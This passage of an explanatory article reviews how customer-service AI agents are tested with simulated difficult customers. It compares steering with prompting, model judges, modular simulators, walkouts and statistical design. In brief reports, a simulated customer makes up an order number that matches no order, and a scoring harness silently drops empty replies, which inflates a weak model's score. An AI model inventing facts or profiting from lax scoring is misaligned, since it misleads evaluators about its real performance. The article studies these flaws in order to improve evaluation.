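He and colleagues describe this as stability, but the trait stayed level in only a quarter of the steered conversations. In more than half it grew, even though the vector's strength was fixed. One possible reason is that the model continues in the style of the customer's earlier messages while the vector keeps intensifying the trait. Growing impatience is plausible when an agent is failing, but a tester who wants constant impatience would have to adjust the vector's strength during the conversation. Fading can also be realistic, since a real customer may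 calm down once the agent starts to help.

To test mixtures, He and colleagues generated 240 five-turn conversations per method, each combining two traits, and asked people which traits they saw. People named both correctly in 62.5% of the steered conversations and 37.9% of the prompted ones. With prompting, one trait often hid the other. When prompts combined impatience with incoherence, people noticed the impatience every time but the incoherence in only 2.5% of conversations. Steering raised the second figure to 42.5%, but most of these customers still didn't come across as incoherent.

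The researchers repeated some of the tests with Qwen3-8B as the customer and got weaker results. People preferred steering to fine-tuning for realism 60.63% of the time, but the trait faded in 62.57% of steered conversations, compared with 72.55% of fine-tuned ones. How long traits lasted on Llama may therefore depend on the model, or on how well the researchers had tuned the steering strength for it.

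### Why a model judge preferred the prompted customers

He and colleagues also gave the tests to Claude Sonnet 4. On mixed traits, its results reversed the human ranking of prompting and steering. It named both traits correctly in 70.4% of prompted conversations and 21.7% of steered ones. The prompted customers often announced their traits with phrases such as "I'm confused", and the model seems to have relied on those phrases. People were better than the model at recognising a trait from the customer's behaviour.

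A tester who relied on this judge would have chosen the method that people found worst at mixing traits. Rewriting a persona prompt until an automatic judge detects the trait may also produce a customer who keeps naming an emotion instead of showing it.

The judge did better when comparing the strength of a known trait. It identified the stronger conversation in 77.5% of prompted pairs and 95.0% of steered ones, close to the human figures. It also rated prompted traits as fading in most conversations, 84.5% compared with 94.3% for human raters. A model judge may therefore be adequate for checking whether a customer is more impatient in one version than in another, but poor at identifying which traits are present.

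The judge rated full fine-tuning as more realistic than steering, the opposite of the human result. He and colleagues suggest that the judge prefers predictable text. In about 80% of the cases where it chose the fine-tuned customer, that customer's text was the more predictable of the two. But the fine-tuned text was more predictable in roughly 72% to 84% of all pairs, depending on the model used to measure predictability, so a figure of about 80% would be expected even if predictability had no influence on the judge. The reason for its preference remains unclear.

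Scores designed to measure personas are also limited. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tests such a score on pairs of conversations, one intact and one with an altered persona. The score was higher for the intact conversation 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging the score over hundreds of conversations could reveal that a simulator has lost its persona, but the score for a single conversation would often be wrong, so a tester still needs people to read a sample.

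### The limits of the steered customer

Steering requires access to a model's activations. Testers can get this by running an open model on their own machines. Ordinary commercial interfaces to closed models such as GPT and Claude don't provide it, so testers can prompt the best closed models but can't steer them.

In their main tests, He and colleagues used a steered Llama model with 8 billion weights, small by current standards, as the customer. They argue that it is good enough because GPT-4o, as the agent, had similar success rates whether the customer was the unsteered Llama or GPT-4o itself. The rates differed by about 5 points in three domains and by 11 in telecom (55% with Llama and 44% with GPT-4o), so the small model isn't a perfect substitute even without an added trait.

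The model's messages can also sound unlike a customer's. In one telehealth conversation from τ-Trait, a version of τ-bench with steered customers, the patient asks the agent to "Break down the process into a comprehensive list". People write to chatbots this way, but the phrasing is odd for a confused patient booking an appointment.

A strong vector can damage the rest of the message as well. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered the same Llama model toward 50 behaviors and had GPT-4.1 score the answers out of 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 for showing the trait, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting. But across all the behaviors, relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. As the steering strength increased, the trait became clearer at first and then less clear, while relevance and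 coherence kept falling.

Those averages include impersonations of famous people, which steering handled badly, so they probably overstate the damage for a trait such as impatience. But a simulated customer also has to pass on an order number and keep track of its request, and none of the four tests by He and colleagues checks this. The safest steering strength makes the trait visible without disrupting the request. *Persona Dosing* (2026) proposes a method that calculates how strongly to intervene to reach a trait score the tester chooses.

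Jeong and colleagues found another problem when they steered a simulated math student toward the general user role. The student's writing became more like that of real students, but at the highest steering strength it expressed doubt in 57.2% of messages, compared with 33.7% for people, and made mistakes in 24.7%, compared with 9.7% for people. Steering also blurred the differences between individual students' profiles. They used a different vector from He and colleagues, but the result suggests that a simulated customer can become more human in style while becoming less accurate in behavior.

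TraitBasis also covers only four traits. Anger isn't one of them, although the vector for confusion includes some. The researchers work at Collinear AI, whose business includes simulation, so the company has an interest in the method doing well. Their results come from people who compared conversations under controlled conditions, which is better evidence than a company's impression of its own product. The comparison would be much more convincing if an independent group repeated it with a larger model and used the same model to play both the steered and the prompted customers.

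### Whether a trait governs what the customer does

All of these tests measure how the customer writes. A customer also makes decisions, such as accepting an offer or ending the conversation, and a model can sound impatient but keep waiting indefinitely. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether a persona also affects what a model does.

The benchmark has 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits. Each model receives a profile of hundreds of facts, one of which is the trait, and then an everyday task that doesn't mention it. For example, a model playing a vegan orders dinner, and a program checks that everything in the basket is plant-based. The model may have to fill in a survey, chat with an assistant, use a website or operate a desktop application. Programs carry out nearly four-fifths of the checks, so a model can't pass most of them just by sounding like the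 character.

The best of the 20 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 84.7% of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 82.9%, GPT-6 Astra 82.1% and the weakest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, 50.5%. A prompt alone can therefore make a good 2026 model act on a trait most of the time. He and colleagues tested prompting on the older GPT-4.1. A newer model might stay impatient for longer, but AgentPersonaBench doesn't measure whether a trait fades during a conversation.

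Passing a situation in one form didn't guarantee passing it in another. Huang and colleagues compared 140 situations that existed in all four forms. GPT-6 Astra passed between 80.0% and 89.3% of them in each form but only 64.3% in all four. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna passed 37.9% in all four. Luna scored 15.7 points lower in chat than in the survey, while Astra scored about the same in both. In the chats, the assistant keeps suggesting choices that don't fit the persona, such as "just one salmon night?" for the vegan. Service agents make suggestions too, and a weak simulator might accept an offer that its persona should refuse.

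Even the strongest models sometimes failed to stay in character. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 played a person who distrusts social media and had to set up a new device, both installed photo-sharing and public-feed apps. GPT-6 Sol, which scored lower overall, chose private notes and a weather app.

Tasks that involved several traits were harder. GPT-6 Luna passed 74.4% of tasks with one trait and 45.7% of those with several, usually three. This drop doesn't show that the traits interfered with each other, because a model with a 74.4% chance of following each of three unrelated traits would follow all three only about 41% of the time (0.744 cubed). Huang and colleagues make the same general point and say that a fair test would need to use the same situations with one trait and with several.

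Most of these traits are tastes, habits and values, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about angry or impatient customers. The most important action for an impatient customer is leaving. Jeong and colleagues tested whether Qwen 3.5 9B could predict, at each turn of 735 real chatbot conversations, if the user would give up or continue. Without steering, the model predicted an early exit in 48.4% of conversations. Using the vector to steer it strongly toward the user role raised this to 66.8%, but did not improve its timing. With or without steering, it picked the turn at which the person really left in only 4.4% of conversations.

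## Keeping the task solvable when the customer is difficult

If an impatient customer leaves before giving the order number, the agent scores zero on a task that no agent could have completed. Testers can prevent this by simulating a customer who is unpleasant but always supplies every necessary fact, as Shim and colleagues did. Alternatively, they can let the customer leave and count that as a failure, as τ-Emotion-Bench does.

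### A cooperative customer underneath

Shim and colleagues start with the ordinary τ-bench customer, played by GPT-4.1-mini, and make it reliable before adding any difficult behaviour. They split the customer's goal into separate pieces of information. In one airline task, the customer wants to postpone a trip from Atlanta to Philadelphia by a day. The pieces are the user ID, the route, the new date, the wish for the cheapest economy flight, and the refund to the original payment method.

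After every customer message, a language model receives the conversation so far and a numbered list of the facts the customer hasn't yet given. It identifies the facts stated explicitly in the new message, and the software crosses them off the list. If the customer tries to end the conversation while any facts are left, a separate prompt tells a model to add a sentence containing them.

A customer who has given every fact can also leave too early. In one example, the agent lists a flight's details and asks for confirmation. The customer tells it to go ahead but adds the stop marker to the same message, which would end the run before the agent could book the flight. A further check therefore removes the marker unless the customer is only saying thanks or wants to stop out of anger. An angry customer can still leave, but only once the agent has all the facts.

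Separate modules then add the difficult behaviour:

- **Impossible requests:** a model invents these after reading the customer's goal and the list of the agent's tools.
- **Digressions:** a model writes an unrelated remark to suit a randomly chosen persona and merges it into the customer's message.
- **Incomplete messages:** a model rewrites the message in the style of five fragments from real chatbot conversations, or the software cuts it off at a random point. The tracker marks any lost facts as unsent, so the customer has to give them again.
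- **Impatience:** a model writes angry messages when the agent fails or seems slow.

With a persona prompt, one model must both keep track of the facts and produce the persona's behavior. Here, the cooperative customer keeps track of the facts, and the modules add most of the persona's behavior.

### One impatient conversation

The impatient customer starts out calm but can get angry when the agent says that it can't fulfil a request, or when the agent still hasn't finished after the customer has supplied everything. The probability of an outburst rises with each of these events. If it were 20% at the first event, 40% at the second and 60% at the third, the customer would have about a 19% chance of staying calm through all three (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4).

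For each outburst, the software randomly chooses an insult, a threat or a demand to hurry, and the prompt sets one of three levels of anger. After the first outburst, another prompt tells a model to rewrite the customer's ordinary messages in a dry, sarcastic tone without changing the facts.

Shim and colleagues include an example conversation from their version of MultiWOZ, an older collection of dialogues about booking restaurants, hotels, trains and taxis in Cambridge. The customer asks for a cheap Welsh restaurant in the city centre, and the agent finds none. The customer replies, "I can't believe you couldn't find one decent Welsh restaurant!" but then agrees to try Chinese food, and the agent offers three places.

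The customer sends five angry messages in a row, including a threat of legal action, instead of choosing one of the original three restaurants. The agent keeps apologising and eventually lists seven restaurants of various kinds. The customer then books a table at one of the original three, adding, "Let's hope this goes smoothly." After that the customer is only sarcastic, asking for a train for "the same charming group of 4 people", and the agent books it.

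The two triggers don't easily explain some of these outbursts. The agent had just found what the customer asked for, and the customer hadn't yet given the details of the table or the train. The model that detects failures compares the agent's reply with the customer's original goal, so it may have kept flagging the missing Welsh restaurant.

The agent eventually got every fact, but for five messages it received no new information. Impatience therefore delayed the information as well as changing the tone. The delay could make the agent fail the task, because each run allows only 30 steps and every reply or tool call uses one. When the researchers raised the limit to 50 for their two weakest agents, much of the gap between easy and difficult customers remained, so the limit explains only part of it.

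### Repeating runs in which a fact is missing

After each run, Shim and colleagues apply the tracker's method again to all the customer's messages. If the messages include every piece of information the agent needs, the run has goal alignment. If any piece is missing, they discard the run and repeat it until none is missing.

In a sample log published with Shim and colleagues' code, 6 of 356 runs failed the first check, one failed the second and none failed the third. The agent's success rate was 90.7% each time.

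In a larger set of 1,230 conversations, 37 failed the check. In 18 of these, the customer had said everything, but the checker missed it, for example by not recognising "Visa" as a credit card. In another 10, the customer never mentioned a backup plan because the first plan had worked. In the other 9, the customer left out a background remark such as "I'm getting into gaming". No customer in these 37 conversations withheld a fact that the agent needed, so the tracker seems to prevent most such omissions before the final check.

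Repeating runs can slightly distort the sample, because the researchers discard a run that went well if the agent books the customer's first choice and the backup plan never comes up. They argue that the repeated runs better reflect what the task was meant to test. There are so few of these cases that the effect on the scores should be small.

The check has been tested on only 40 conversations, half of which had passed. One graduate student's judgments of them had a correlation of 0.77 with the model's. Because the tracker and the final check use the same prompt, the check could repeat the tracker's mistake when the tracker wrongly crosses off a fact. Goal alignment also doesn't rule out false statements. A customer who gives the right order number and later confirms the wrong item would still pass.

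Apart from such cases, a failed run means the agent had the facts it needed and still didn't complete the task, which is a much better basis for blaming the agent than a raw success rate.

The drawback is that the customers are unnaturally persistent. In one airline conversation, the agent explains early on that the customer's ticket doesn't qualify for cancellation. The customer goes on to demand a voucher, half the money, a tenth of the money and bonus miles, and sends more than twenty messages, where many people would have given up.

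When this customer asked for a supervisor, the agent couldn't provide one, because Shim and colleagues had removed the tool that transfers a customer to a person. In an earlier test of 240 runs per condition, GPT-4.1-mini had used that tool 17 times with cooperative customers and 87 times with impatient ones. The researchers worried that transfers would dominate the results, so they also left out the eight tasks in which a transfer was the right answer.

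That makes it easier to see how agents cope when they have to continue. But impatience made transferred calls five times as common, and a company that pays staff to take them would want to know that.

### The same behaviour written only as a prompt

To test whether the modules made a difference, Shim and colleagues also built a customer with no tracker or other modules, whose prompt only described the difficult behaviour. They combined two behaviours at a time and counted only runs with goal alignment. The table gives the success rates on MultiWOZ with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent.

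| Customer's behaviour | Prompt only | Modules | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 93.5% | 92.7% | −0.8 |
| Impatience and impossible requests | 84.6% | 82.3% | −2.3 |
| Digressions and impossible requests | 84.6% | 86.0% | +1.4 |
| Impatience and digressions | 90.2% | 82.9% | −7.3 |
| Digressions and incomplete messages | 87.6% | 76.1% | −11.5 |
| Incomplete messages and impossible requests | 90.4% | 78.1% | −12.3 |
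| Impatience and incomplete messages | 92.4% | 80.1% | −12.3 |

Impatience and incomplete messages lower the success rate by 1.1 points with the prompt-only customer and by 12.6 points with the modular one. The agent and the tasks are the same, so the measured effect of a trait depends heavily on how the tester builds it into the customer. A tester using the prompt-only customer would conclude that these two behaviours barely matter.

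Missing facts don't explain the difference, because 97.5% of the prompt-only runs and 96.3% of the modular runs for this pair of behaviours had goal alignment at the first attempt.

The three largest differences all involve incomplete messages. A model told to write badly may still produce something readable, but software that cuts a sentence in half always leaves a fragment. The modules made less difference in the other combinations, and in one the modular customer was slightly easier for the agent.

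Complete gibberish from a customer would also lower an agent's score, so a lower score doesn't show that a customer is more realistic. The researchers therefore showed nine people pairs of conversations, one from each version of the customer, and asked which customer's difficult behaviour seemed more realistic. Three people judged each pair. They chose the modular customer about 70% of the time overall, and 83.3% of the time when impatience was the only difficult behaviour.

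This is evidence that the modules imitate the behaviour better. It doesn't show that the effect is really 12.6 points, because the people judged the customer's messages and didn't test whether the agent would have failed with a real customer.

### Letting the customer leave

*Towards Emotion-Aware User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2020) noted that real users often end disappointing conversations early, and that most simulators of the time modeled an ideal, cooperative user.

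In τ-Emotion-Bench, by Singh and colleagues, the customer can end a conversation with either a normal stop marker or one that means the customer is too dissatisfied to continue. If the customer uses the second marker before the task is complete, the agent scores −1, compared with 0 for an ordinary failure and 1 for a success.

Under this rule, the agent has to keep the customer as well as solve the task:

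success rate = share of customers who stay × success rate among those who stay

Suppose one agent keeps 90% of its customers and solves the task for 80% of those, while another keeps everyone and solves 72% of the tasks. Both succeed 72% of the time, but the first needs to lose fewer customers and the second needs to make fewer mistakes.

Shim and colleagues' simulator instead measures how often the agent would succeed if every customer stayed long enough to supply the facts. For the first agent, that rate would probably be below 80%, because customers tend to abandon conversations that are already going badly.

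Reporting walkouts separately makes the combined score easier to interpret, because their frequency can vary widely between domains. In the training data of Singh and colleagues, with Qwen3.8-27B as the agent and Qwen3-235B as the customer, dissatisfied customers ended 526 of 7,048 runs (7.5%). They ended 29% of the runs in the school domain, where walkouts made up almost half of all failures, but only one of 243 in the restaurant domain. An agent's school score therefore depends far more than its restaurant score on the customer's willingness to stay.

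Excited customers account for 29.3% of these walkouts, more than the frustrated and exasperated ones combined (20.5%), so anger isn't the main reason customers leave. The excited share is high partly because the data contain many excited customers. Frustration and exasperation are still more common among walkouts than among ordinary failures (12.3%).

Unnecessary questions from the agent can make customers leave, but so can company rules, such as those requiring an identity check and an explicit yes before every change.

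Singh and colleagues had a model classify customers' reasons for leaving as a dismissive tone, ignored emotional cues, procedural friction or emotional neglect. None of these options covers a simulated customer that left without a good reason. The choice of simulator matters, since every agent scored higher when GLM-5.2 played the customer, but Singh and colleagues don't say how much of the increase came from fewer walkouts.

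### Failures caused by the simulated customer

A simulated customer can cause a run to fail without being difficult. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, October 2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, used GPT-5.6 Sol to read every failed run of two agents and attribute each failure to the agent, the simulated customer or the test itself. GLM-5.2 played the customer in every run.

When GLM-5.2 was also the agent, it failed 63 of 342 retail runs. The judge attributed 36 of these failures to the customer, 23 to the agent and 4 to the test. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the judge attributed 16 of 51 failures to the customer.

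The simulated customer's errors can change which agent looks better. On the retail tasks, Qwen3.5-397B succeeded 85.1% of the time and GLM-5.2 81.6%. Without the runs that the judge blamed on the customer, GLM-5.2 would lead by 91.2% to 89.3%. Customer errors may account for a larger share of the remaining failures when the agent is better.

Most of the customer's errors were ending the conversation before the task was complete, which Shim and colleagues' ending check is meant to prevent. Yano and colleagues found a simpler remedy. They gave the customer its general instructions in English instead of Japanese, while it still spoke Japanese. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, the failures blamed on the customer fell from 36 to 12, and the agent's success rate rose from 81.6% to 89.2%, although the agent had not changed.

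Faulty scoring can also favour the agent. τ-bench's software treated empty or malformed replies as technical faults and, if they persisted, left those runs out of the score. The small model Qwen3.5-4B gave empty replies in half of its airline runs and still scored 93.3% on the English version. When Yano and colleagues counted such replies as failures, its score dropped to 28.7%. In J-tau, they discard a run only if the model playing the customer produced the faulty reply.

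Estimates of how often simulated customers make mistakes vary widely. Singh and colleagues confirmed that the customer had contradicted its instructions in only 1.1% of failed runs, and concluded that emotional instructions don't make the simulator unreliable. But the same model, Qwen3-235B, both played the customer and judged the errors.

Yano and colleagues tested that model as a Japanese-speaking customer, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. The simulated customer made errors serious enough to affect the result in 42% to 52% of runs, depending on the agent. The rate was 18% to 24% for GLM-5.2, so they chose it.

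The two studies used different languages and counted errors differently. Yano and colleagues included cases where the customer skipped a required action or revealed information too early, and they looked at successful runs as well as failed ones. The agent must still have succeeded despite some of these errors, because the judge attributed failures to the customer in at most 11% of GLM-5.2's runs in any domain. Even so, 1.1% probably underestimates how often the customer is at fault.

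In a persona test, mistakes that the simulator makes equally often with and without the trait should largely cancel out when the tester compares the two success rates. A trait that causes extra mistakes distorts the comparison, as when an impatient customer hangs up before the agent can act on a confirmation. Yano and colleagues didn't vary the customer's temper, so their error rates don't show how often a trait causes such mistakes. A tester can check by having the same judge, preferably a model that played neither the customer nor the agent, read failed runs from both the difficult customer and the baseline customer.

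## A controlled comparison of anger, patience and vagueness

An angry customer may also be impatient and vague, so a tester who wants to know which trait makes an agent fail has to separate them. Wang and colleagues tried this in 2025 on ECom-Bench, their test of home-goods support. They simulated eight customers, one for each combination of calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague in speech, and gave all eight the same 20 tasks.

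GPT-4o was the agent and Qwen-Max simulated the customer. A run could last up to 20 turns or ten minutes. In the results, pass^1 is the plain success rate and pass^3 is the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs.

| Emotion | Patience | Style | Pass^1 | Pass^2 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | High | Clear | 58.3% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Angry | High | Clear | 55.0% | 38.3% | 30.0% |
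| Calm | Low | Clear | 48.1% | 31.0% | 20.0% |
| Calm | High | Vague | 45.0% | 29.9% | 20.0% |
| Angry | Low | Clear | 46.6% | 29.9% | 25.0% |
| Angry | High | Vague | 45.0% | 29.9% | 30.0% |
| Calm | Low | Vague | 45.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Angry | Low | Vague | 40.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

### Average effects and combinations

Each trait is present in four of the eight customers, so its average effect is the difference in mean score between those four and the other four. Pass^1 averages 52.0% for the clear customers and 43.75% for the vague ones, so vagueness lowers it by 8.25 points. Low patience lowers it by 5.9 points and anger by 2.45.

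The effect of anger seems to depend on the customer's other traits, which statisticians call an interaction. Anger lowers the agent's score by 3.3 points when the customer is patient and clear, 1.5 when the customer is impatient and clear, and 5.0 when the customer is impatient and vague. It makes no difference when the customer is patient and vague.

Patience shows a larger interaction with vagueness. Low patience lowers performance by an average of 9.3 points with clear customers but only 2.5 with vague ones. This may be because impatience and vagueness cause some of the same tasks to fail, so making a vague customer impatient adds fewer new failures. The three traits together lower performance by 18.3 points, less than the 26.8-point sum of their separate effects.

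### How much of this could be chance

Each simulated customer had 60 conversations, three for each of 20 tasks. There were 35 successes (58.3%) with the calm, patient, clear customer and 33 (55.0%) with the angry version, so the 3.3-point effect of anger comes from a difference of two conversations.

The 48.1% score for the calm, impatient, clear customer can't come from 60 complete runs, because 28 successes would give 46.7% and 29 would give 48.3%. Some runs may be missing from that row, or it may contain an error.

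Pass^3 moves in even larger steps, because each task is worth 5 points. For the patient, vague customer it is 20% when the customer is calm and 30% when the customer is angry, as if anger made the agent more reliable. The three scores in each row are enough to work out how often the agent solved each task:

| Successes in three runs | Tasks with the calm, patient, vague customer | Tasks with the angry, patient, vague customer |
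|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 0 | 7 | 5 |

The agent succeeded in 27 of 60 runs with each customer. Its successes with the angry customer happened to fall on the same tasks more often, and the gap in pass^3 is two tasks.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual error bars are too narrow for samples this small, and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 15% to 52% for 6 tasks out of 20, and from about 8% to 42% for 4 out of 20.

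The ranking of the traits also depends on the measure. On pass^3, which Wang and colleagues name as their measure for this experiment, low patience lowers the score by 8.75 points and vagueness lowers it by 6.25. Agents score slightly higher on average with angry customers than with calm ones (23.75% against 22.5%).

The agent's success also varied when nothing changed between runs. In the seven rows with consistent figures, about half of the tasks were ones the agent solved in some runs and failed in others. With that much variation, the gap between any two customers has a standard error, or typical error due to chance, of about 7.6 points. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant only if it is at least twice its standard error.

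An average effect has a smaller standard error of about 3.8 points because it uses all 480 runs. The effect of vagueness, at 2.2 standard errors, is just above the usual significance threshold, while the effects of low patience (1.6) and anger (0.6) are below it. Correcting for testing three traits at once would raise the threshold to about 2.4, and vagueness would then fall below it too. The most convincing result is the 18.3-point gap, about 2.4 standard errors, between the customer with none of the difficult traits and the customer with all three.

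Interactions are harder to measure because they are differences between differences. The effect of anger was 3.3 points when the customer was patient and clear, and zero when the customer was patient and vague. The difference between these two effects has a standard error of about 11 points, so the experiment can't show whether anger matters more when the customer speaks clearly.

Anger may have a small effect. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that adding a short emotional statement to a prompt usually changes a model's accuracy only slightly, and that the change varies with the task, the model and the emotion. Those tests didn't involve a customer who stays angry through a conversation, so they are only indirect evidence about service agents.

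Testers can't remove the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on a benchmark of 500 tasks. An unchanged agent's score on the whole benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across ten repeats, and scores still varied at a temperature of zero. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent produced the same first 93 tokens, then chose slightly different words and searched in a different place. It failed in one run and succeeded in the other. A persona test has a second source of this randomness, because a model also writes the customer's messages.

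### Choosing tasks that personas affect

ECom-Bench has 53 tasks. For this experiment, Wang and colleagues picked 20 that were "significantly influenced by persona settings". They don't say how they measured the influence or whether they reran the tasks after picking them.

Using the same runs to pick tasks and measure effects can show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose anger has no effect, the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, and a tester runs all 53 tasks three times with a calm customer and three times with an angry one. By chance, about 18 tasks will have fewer successes with the angry customer. If the tester reports only those tasks, anger will appear to lower the success rate by about 45 percentage points.

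The effects in ECom-Bench are much smaller than that, so the selection was probably not this crude. New runs after the selection would also have removed this error. But even then, the results would apply only to tasks that are sensitive to personas. If the other 33 tasks weren't affected, vagueness would lower the score on the full benchmark by 3.1 points instead of 8.25, and anger would lower it by less than 1.

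Picking sensitive tasks is reasonable for studying how a trait causes failures, because it produces more failures to examine. But a company that wants to know how much worse its agent does with vague customers needs tasks that are representative of the agent's ordinary work.

### Testing the explanations

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for each trait:

- Anger puts the agent under pressure, and it makes up an answer instead of calling a tool.
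- Impatient customers leave before they have given the agent the information it needs.
- Vague customers don't provide the right keywords, so the agent chooses the wrong tool or fills in its arguments incorrectly. An argument is a value that the agent passes to a tool, such as an order number.

All three are plausible, but the published results don't test them. Wang and colleagues give no error counts for the eight customers. Their error analysis covers 159 runs of the general benchmark with a different agent, Doubao-1.5-Pro-32k. That agent's most common mistake was a wrong decision, such as calling the wrong tool or looking up the wrong order. The analysis doesn't show whether GPT-4o made any kind of mistake more often when the customer was angry.

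The explanation for anger would be the easiest to check, because ECom-Bench already records skipped lookups. Wang and colleagues report them for each agent, and splitting them by customer would show whether GPT-4o skipped more with angry customers. A skipped lookup doesn't prove that the agent made up an answer, since the conversation may have ended before the agent reached that step. A better log would record, for each factual claim in the agent's messages, whether a tool had already returned that fact.

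For impatience, the log should include the turn at which the customer gave each necessary fact, who ended the conversation, and which facts or steps were still missing. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) describes a case where this can be useful. When the agent refuses a request, the customer says "never mind" and leaves. Company policy requires the agent to then take a callback number and notify the manager, but the customer is gone before it can do either.

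An experiment would test this better than a log. The tester could have both the patient and the impatient customer state every necessary fact in the first message. If impatience mainly cuts off information, most of its effect should disappear. If the effect remains, the customer's tone or early exit must be causing failures in some other way.

To test the explanation for vagueness, a program could compare the arguments in each tool call with the correct values and record whether the customer had already supplied them. A wrong argument is the agent's mistake if the customer had already given the right value. If the customer hadn't, the program should also record whether the agent asked for it. Wang and colleagues' error categories would make the results harder to interpret, because they classify an incorrect order number as a wrong decision, not a wrong argument.

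Their definition of vagueness is also broad. The clear customer is "clear and professional" and the vague one is "vague and colloquial", so a fall in score could come from missing details or from informal language. *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, defines vagueness more narrowly. Its clear user names a precise object, a condition that reproduces the problem or an explicit target, while its vague user gives only an impression or a broad goal. It combines each style with four settings for the user's belief about the cause, including no theory, a correct guess and a wrong one. This separates the effect of saying too little from the effect of sending the agent in the wrong direction.

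The log should also include what the simulated customer says. Wang and colleagues publish a failed run in which a customer with a calm, patient and direct persona asks for a partial refund, an installation appointment and an invoice. The agent gives the refund but can't find the installation details. The customer then gives the order number 1234567890, which it seems to have made up, since the number isn't in its instructions and matches no order. The agent is also partly at fault, because it had just refunded part of the order and should have been able to identify it.

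Logs can also show effects that the success rate doesn't measure. *HAS-Bench* (2026) changed only the customer's persona and kept the tasks and the agent fixed, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer. On telecom tasks, the success rates with the three personas were within 2.6 points of each other. But the agent asked nearly two more questions per task with one persona than with another, which would make the service slower even if the outcome was the same.

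Wang and colleagues have published their code and data, so another group could rerun the experiment with these logs.

### Designing a stronger comparison

A larger version of the experiment could follow these steps:

1. Choose the tasks before running any persona on them, either at random or in proportion to the company's real requests.
2. Write down which comparisons matter most, such as the three average effects.
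3. Run every task with every customer, keeping the agent, the simulator and the limits on length the same.
4. Use a small pilot to estimate how much results vary from run to run, and calculate how many runs the test needs.
5. Compare the customers task by task, and base the uncertainty on the differences between tasks.
6. Correct for the number of comparisons.

It also helps to run the baseline customer twice, as if it were two personas. Any gap between the two sets of runs must be due to chance, so it shows the tester roughly how much noise there is.

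**How many runs.** The necessary number depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the success rate is p₁ with the baseline customer and p₂ with the difficult one. If all runs are independent, the number of runs needed for each customer is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real effect of this size, at 80%.

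For a fall from 50% to 45%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 runs per customer. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes only about 385, because an effect twice as large needs roughly a quarter as many runs. Detecting a fall of 2.45 points, the average for anger in ECom-Bench, would take about 6,500. With 60 runs per customer, a comparison of two customers has 80% power only for falls of about 24 points or more, which is larger than any gap in the ECom-Bench results.

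Crossing the traits reduces the number of runs needed. In a design with eight customers, one for each combination of the three traits, half of the runs involve an angry customer, half an impatient one and half a vague one. With 390 runs per customer, or 3,120 in total, every average effect compares 1,560 runs with 1,560 others. Testing each trait separately against one baseline customer would take 6,240 runs for the same precision. At 15 cents per conversation, roughly what the τ²-bench researchers paid in 2025, the crossed design would cost about $470.

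That many runs is enough to estimate only average effects. Detecting a 5-point difference in the effect of anger between clear and vague customers would take four times as many.

**Pairing by task.** The formula above treats the two sets of runs as unrelated, but they involve the same tasks. A hard task tends to lower the score of both customers, so comparing them on that task cancels out much of its difficulty. Here is an invented example with five tasks and three runs of each:

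| Task | Calm customer | Angry customer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 33.3 |
| C | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| D | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 33.3 |
| E | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Average | 60.0% | 46.7% | 13.3 |

The success rates range from 0% to 100%, while the differences range only from 0 to 33.3 points. If the tester treats the two columns as separate samples of tasks, the 13.3-point effect has a standard error of about 28 points. The same conversations give a standard error of about 8 points if the tester uses the differences, dividing the standard deviation of the last column by the square root of the number of tasks.

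If each task is run only once with each customer, the tester can use McNemar's test, which Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* for comparing two agents on the same tasks. The test counts only the tasks whose outcomes differ between the two customers. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, the agent solves 15 only with the calm customer and 5 only with the angry one. The test statistic is (|15 − 5| − 1)² / (15 + 5) = 4.05, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

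Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning a paired test with K runs of each task for each customer:

number of tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the effect the tester wants to detect. The two σ² terms, one for each customer, measure how much results vary between runs of the same task. ω² measures how much the trait's real effect varies from task to task. More runs per task reduce the σ² terms but not ω².

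The ECom-Bench results suggest a σ² of about 0.17. They don't provide a good estimate of ω², so suppose that the effect of the trait has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, which makes ω² 0.01. To detect a 5-point fall, the tester would need:

| Runs of each task per customer | Tasks | Total runs per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,098 | 1,098 |
| 3 | 387 | 1,161 |
| 10 | 138 | 1,380 |
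| 30 | 67 | 2,010 |

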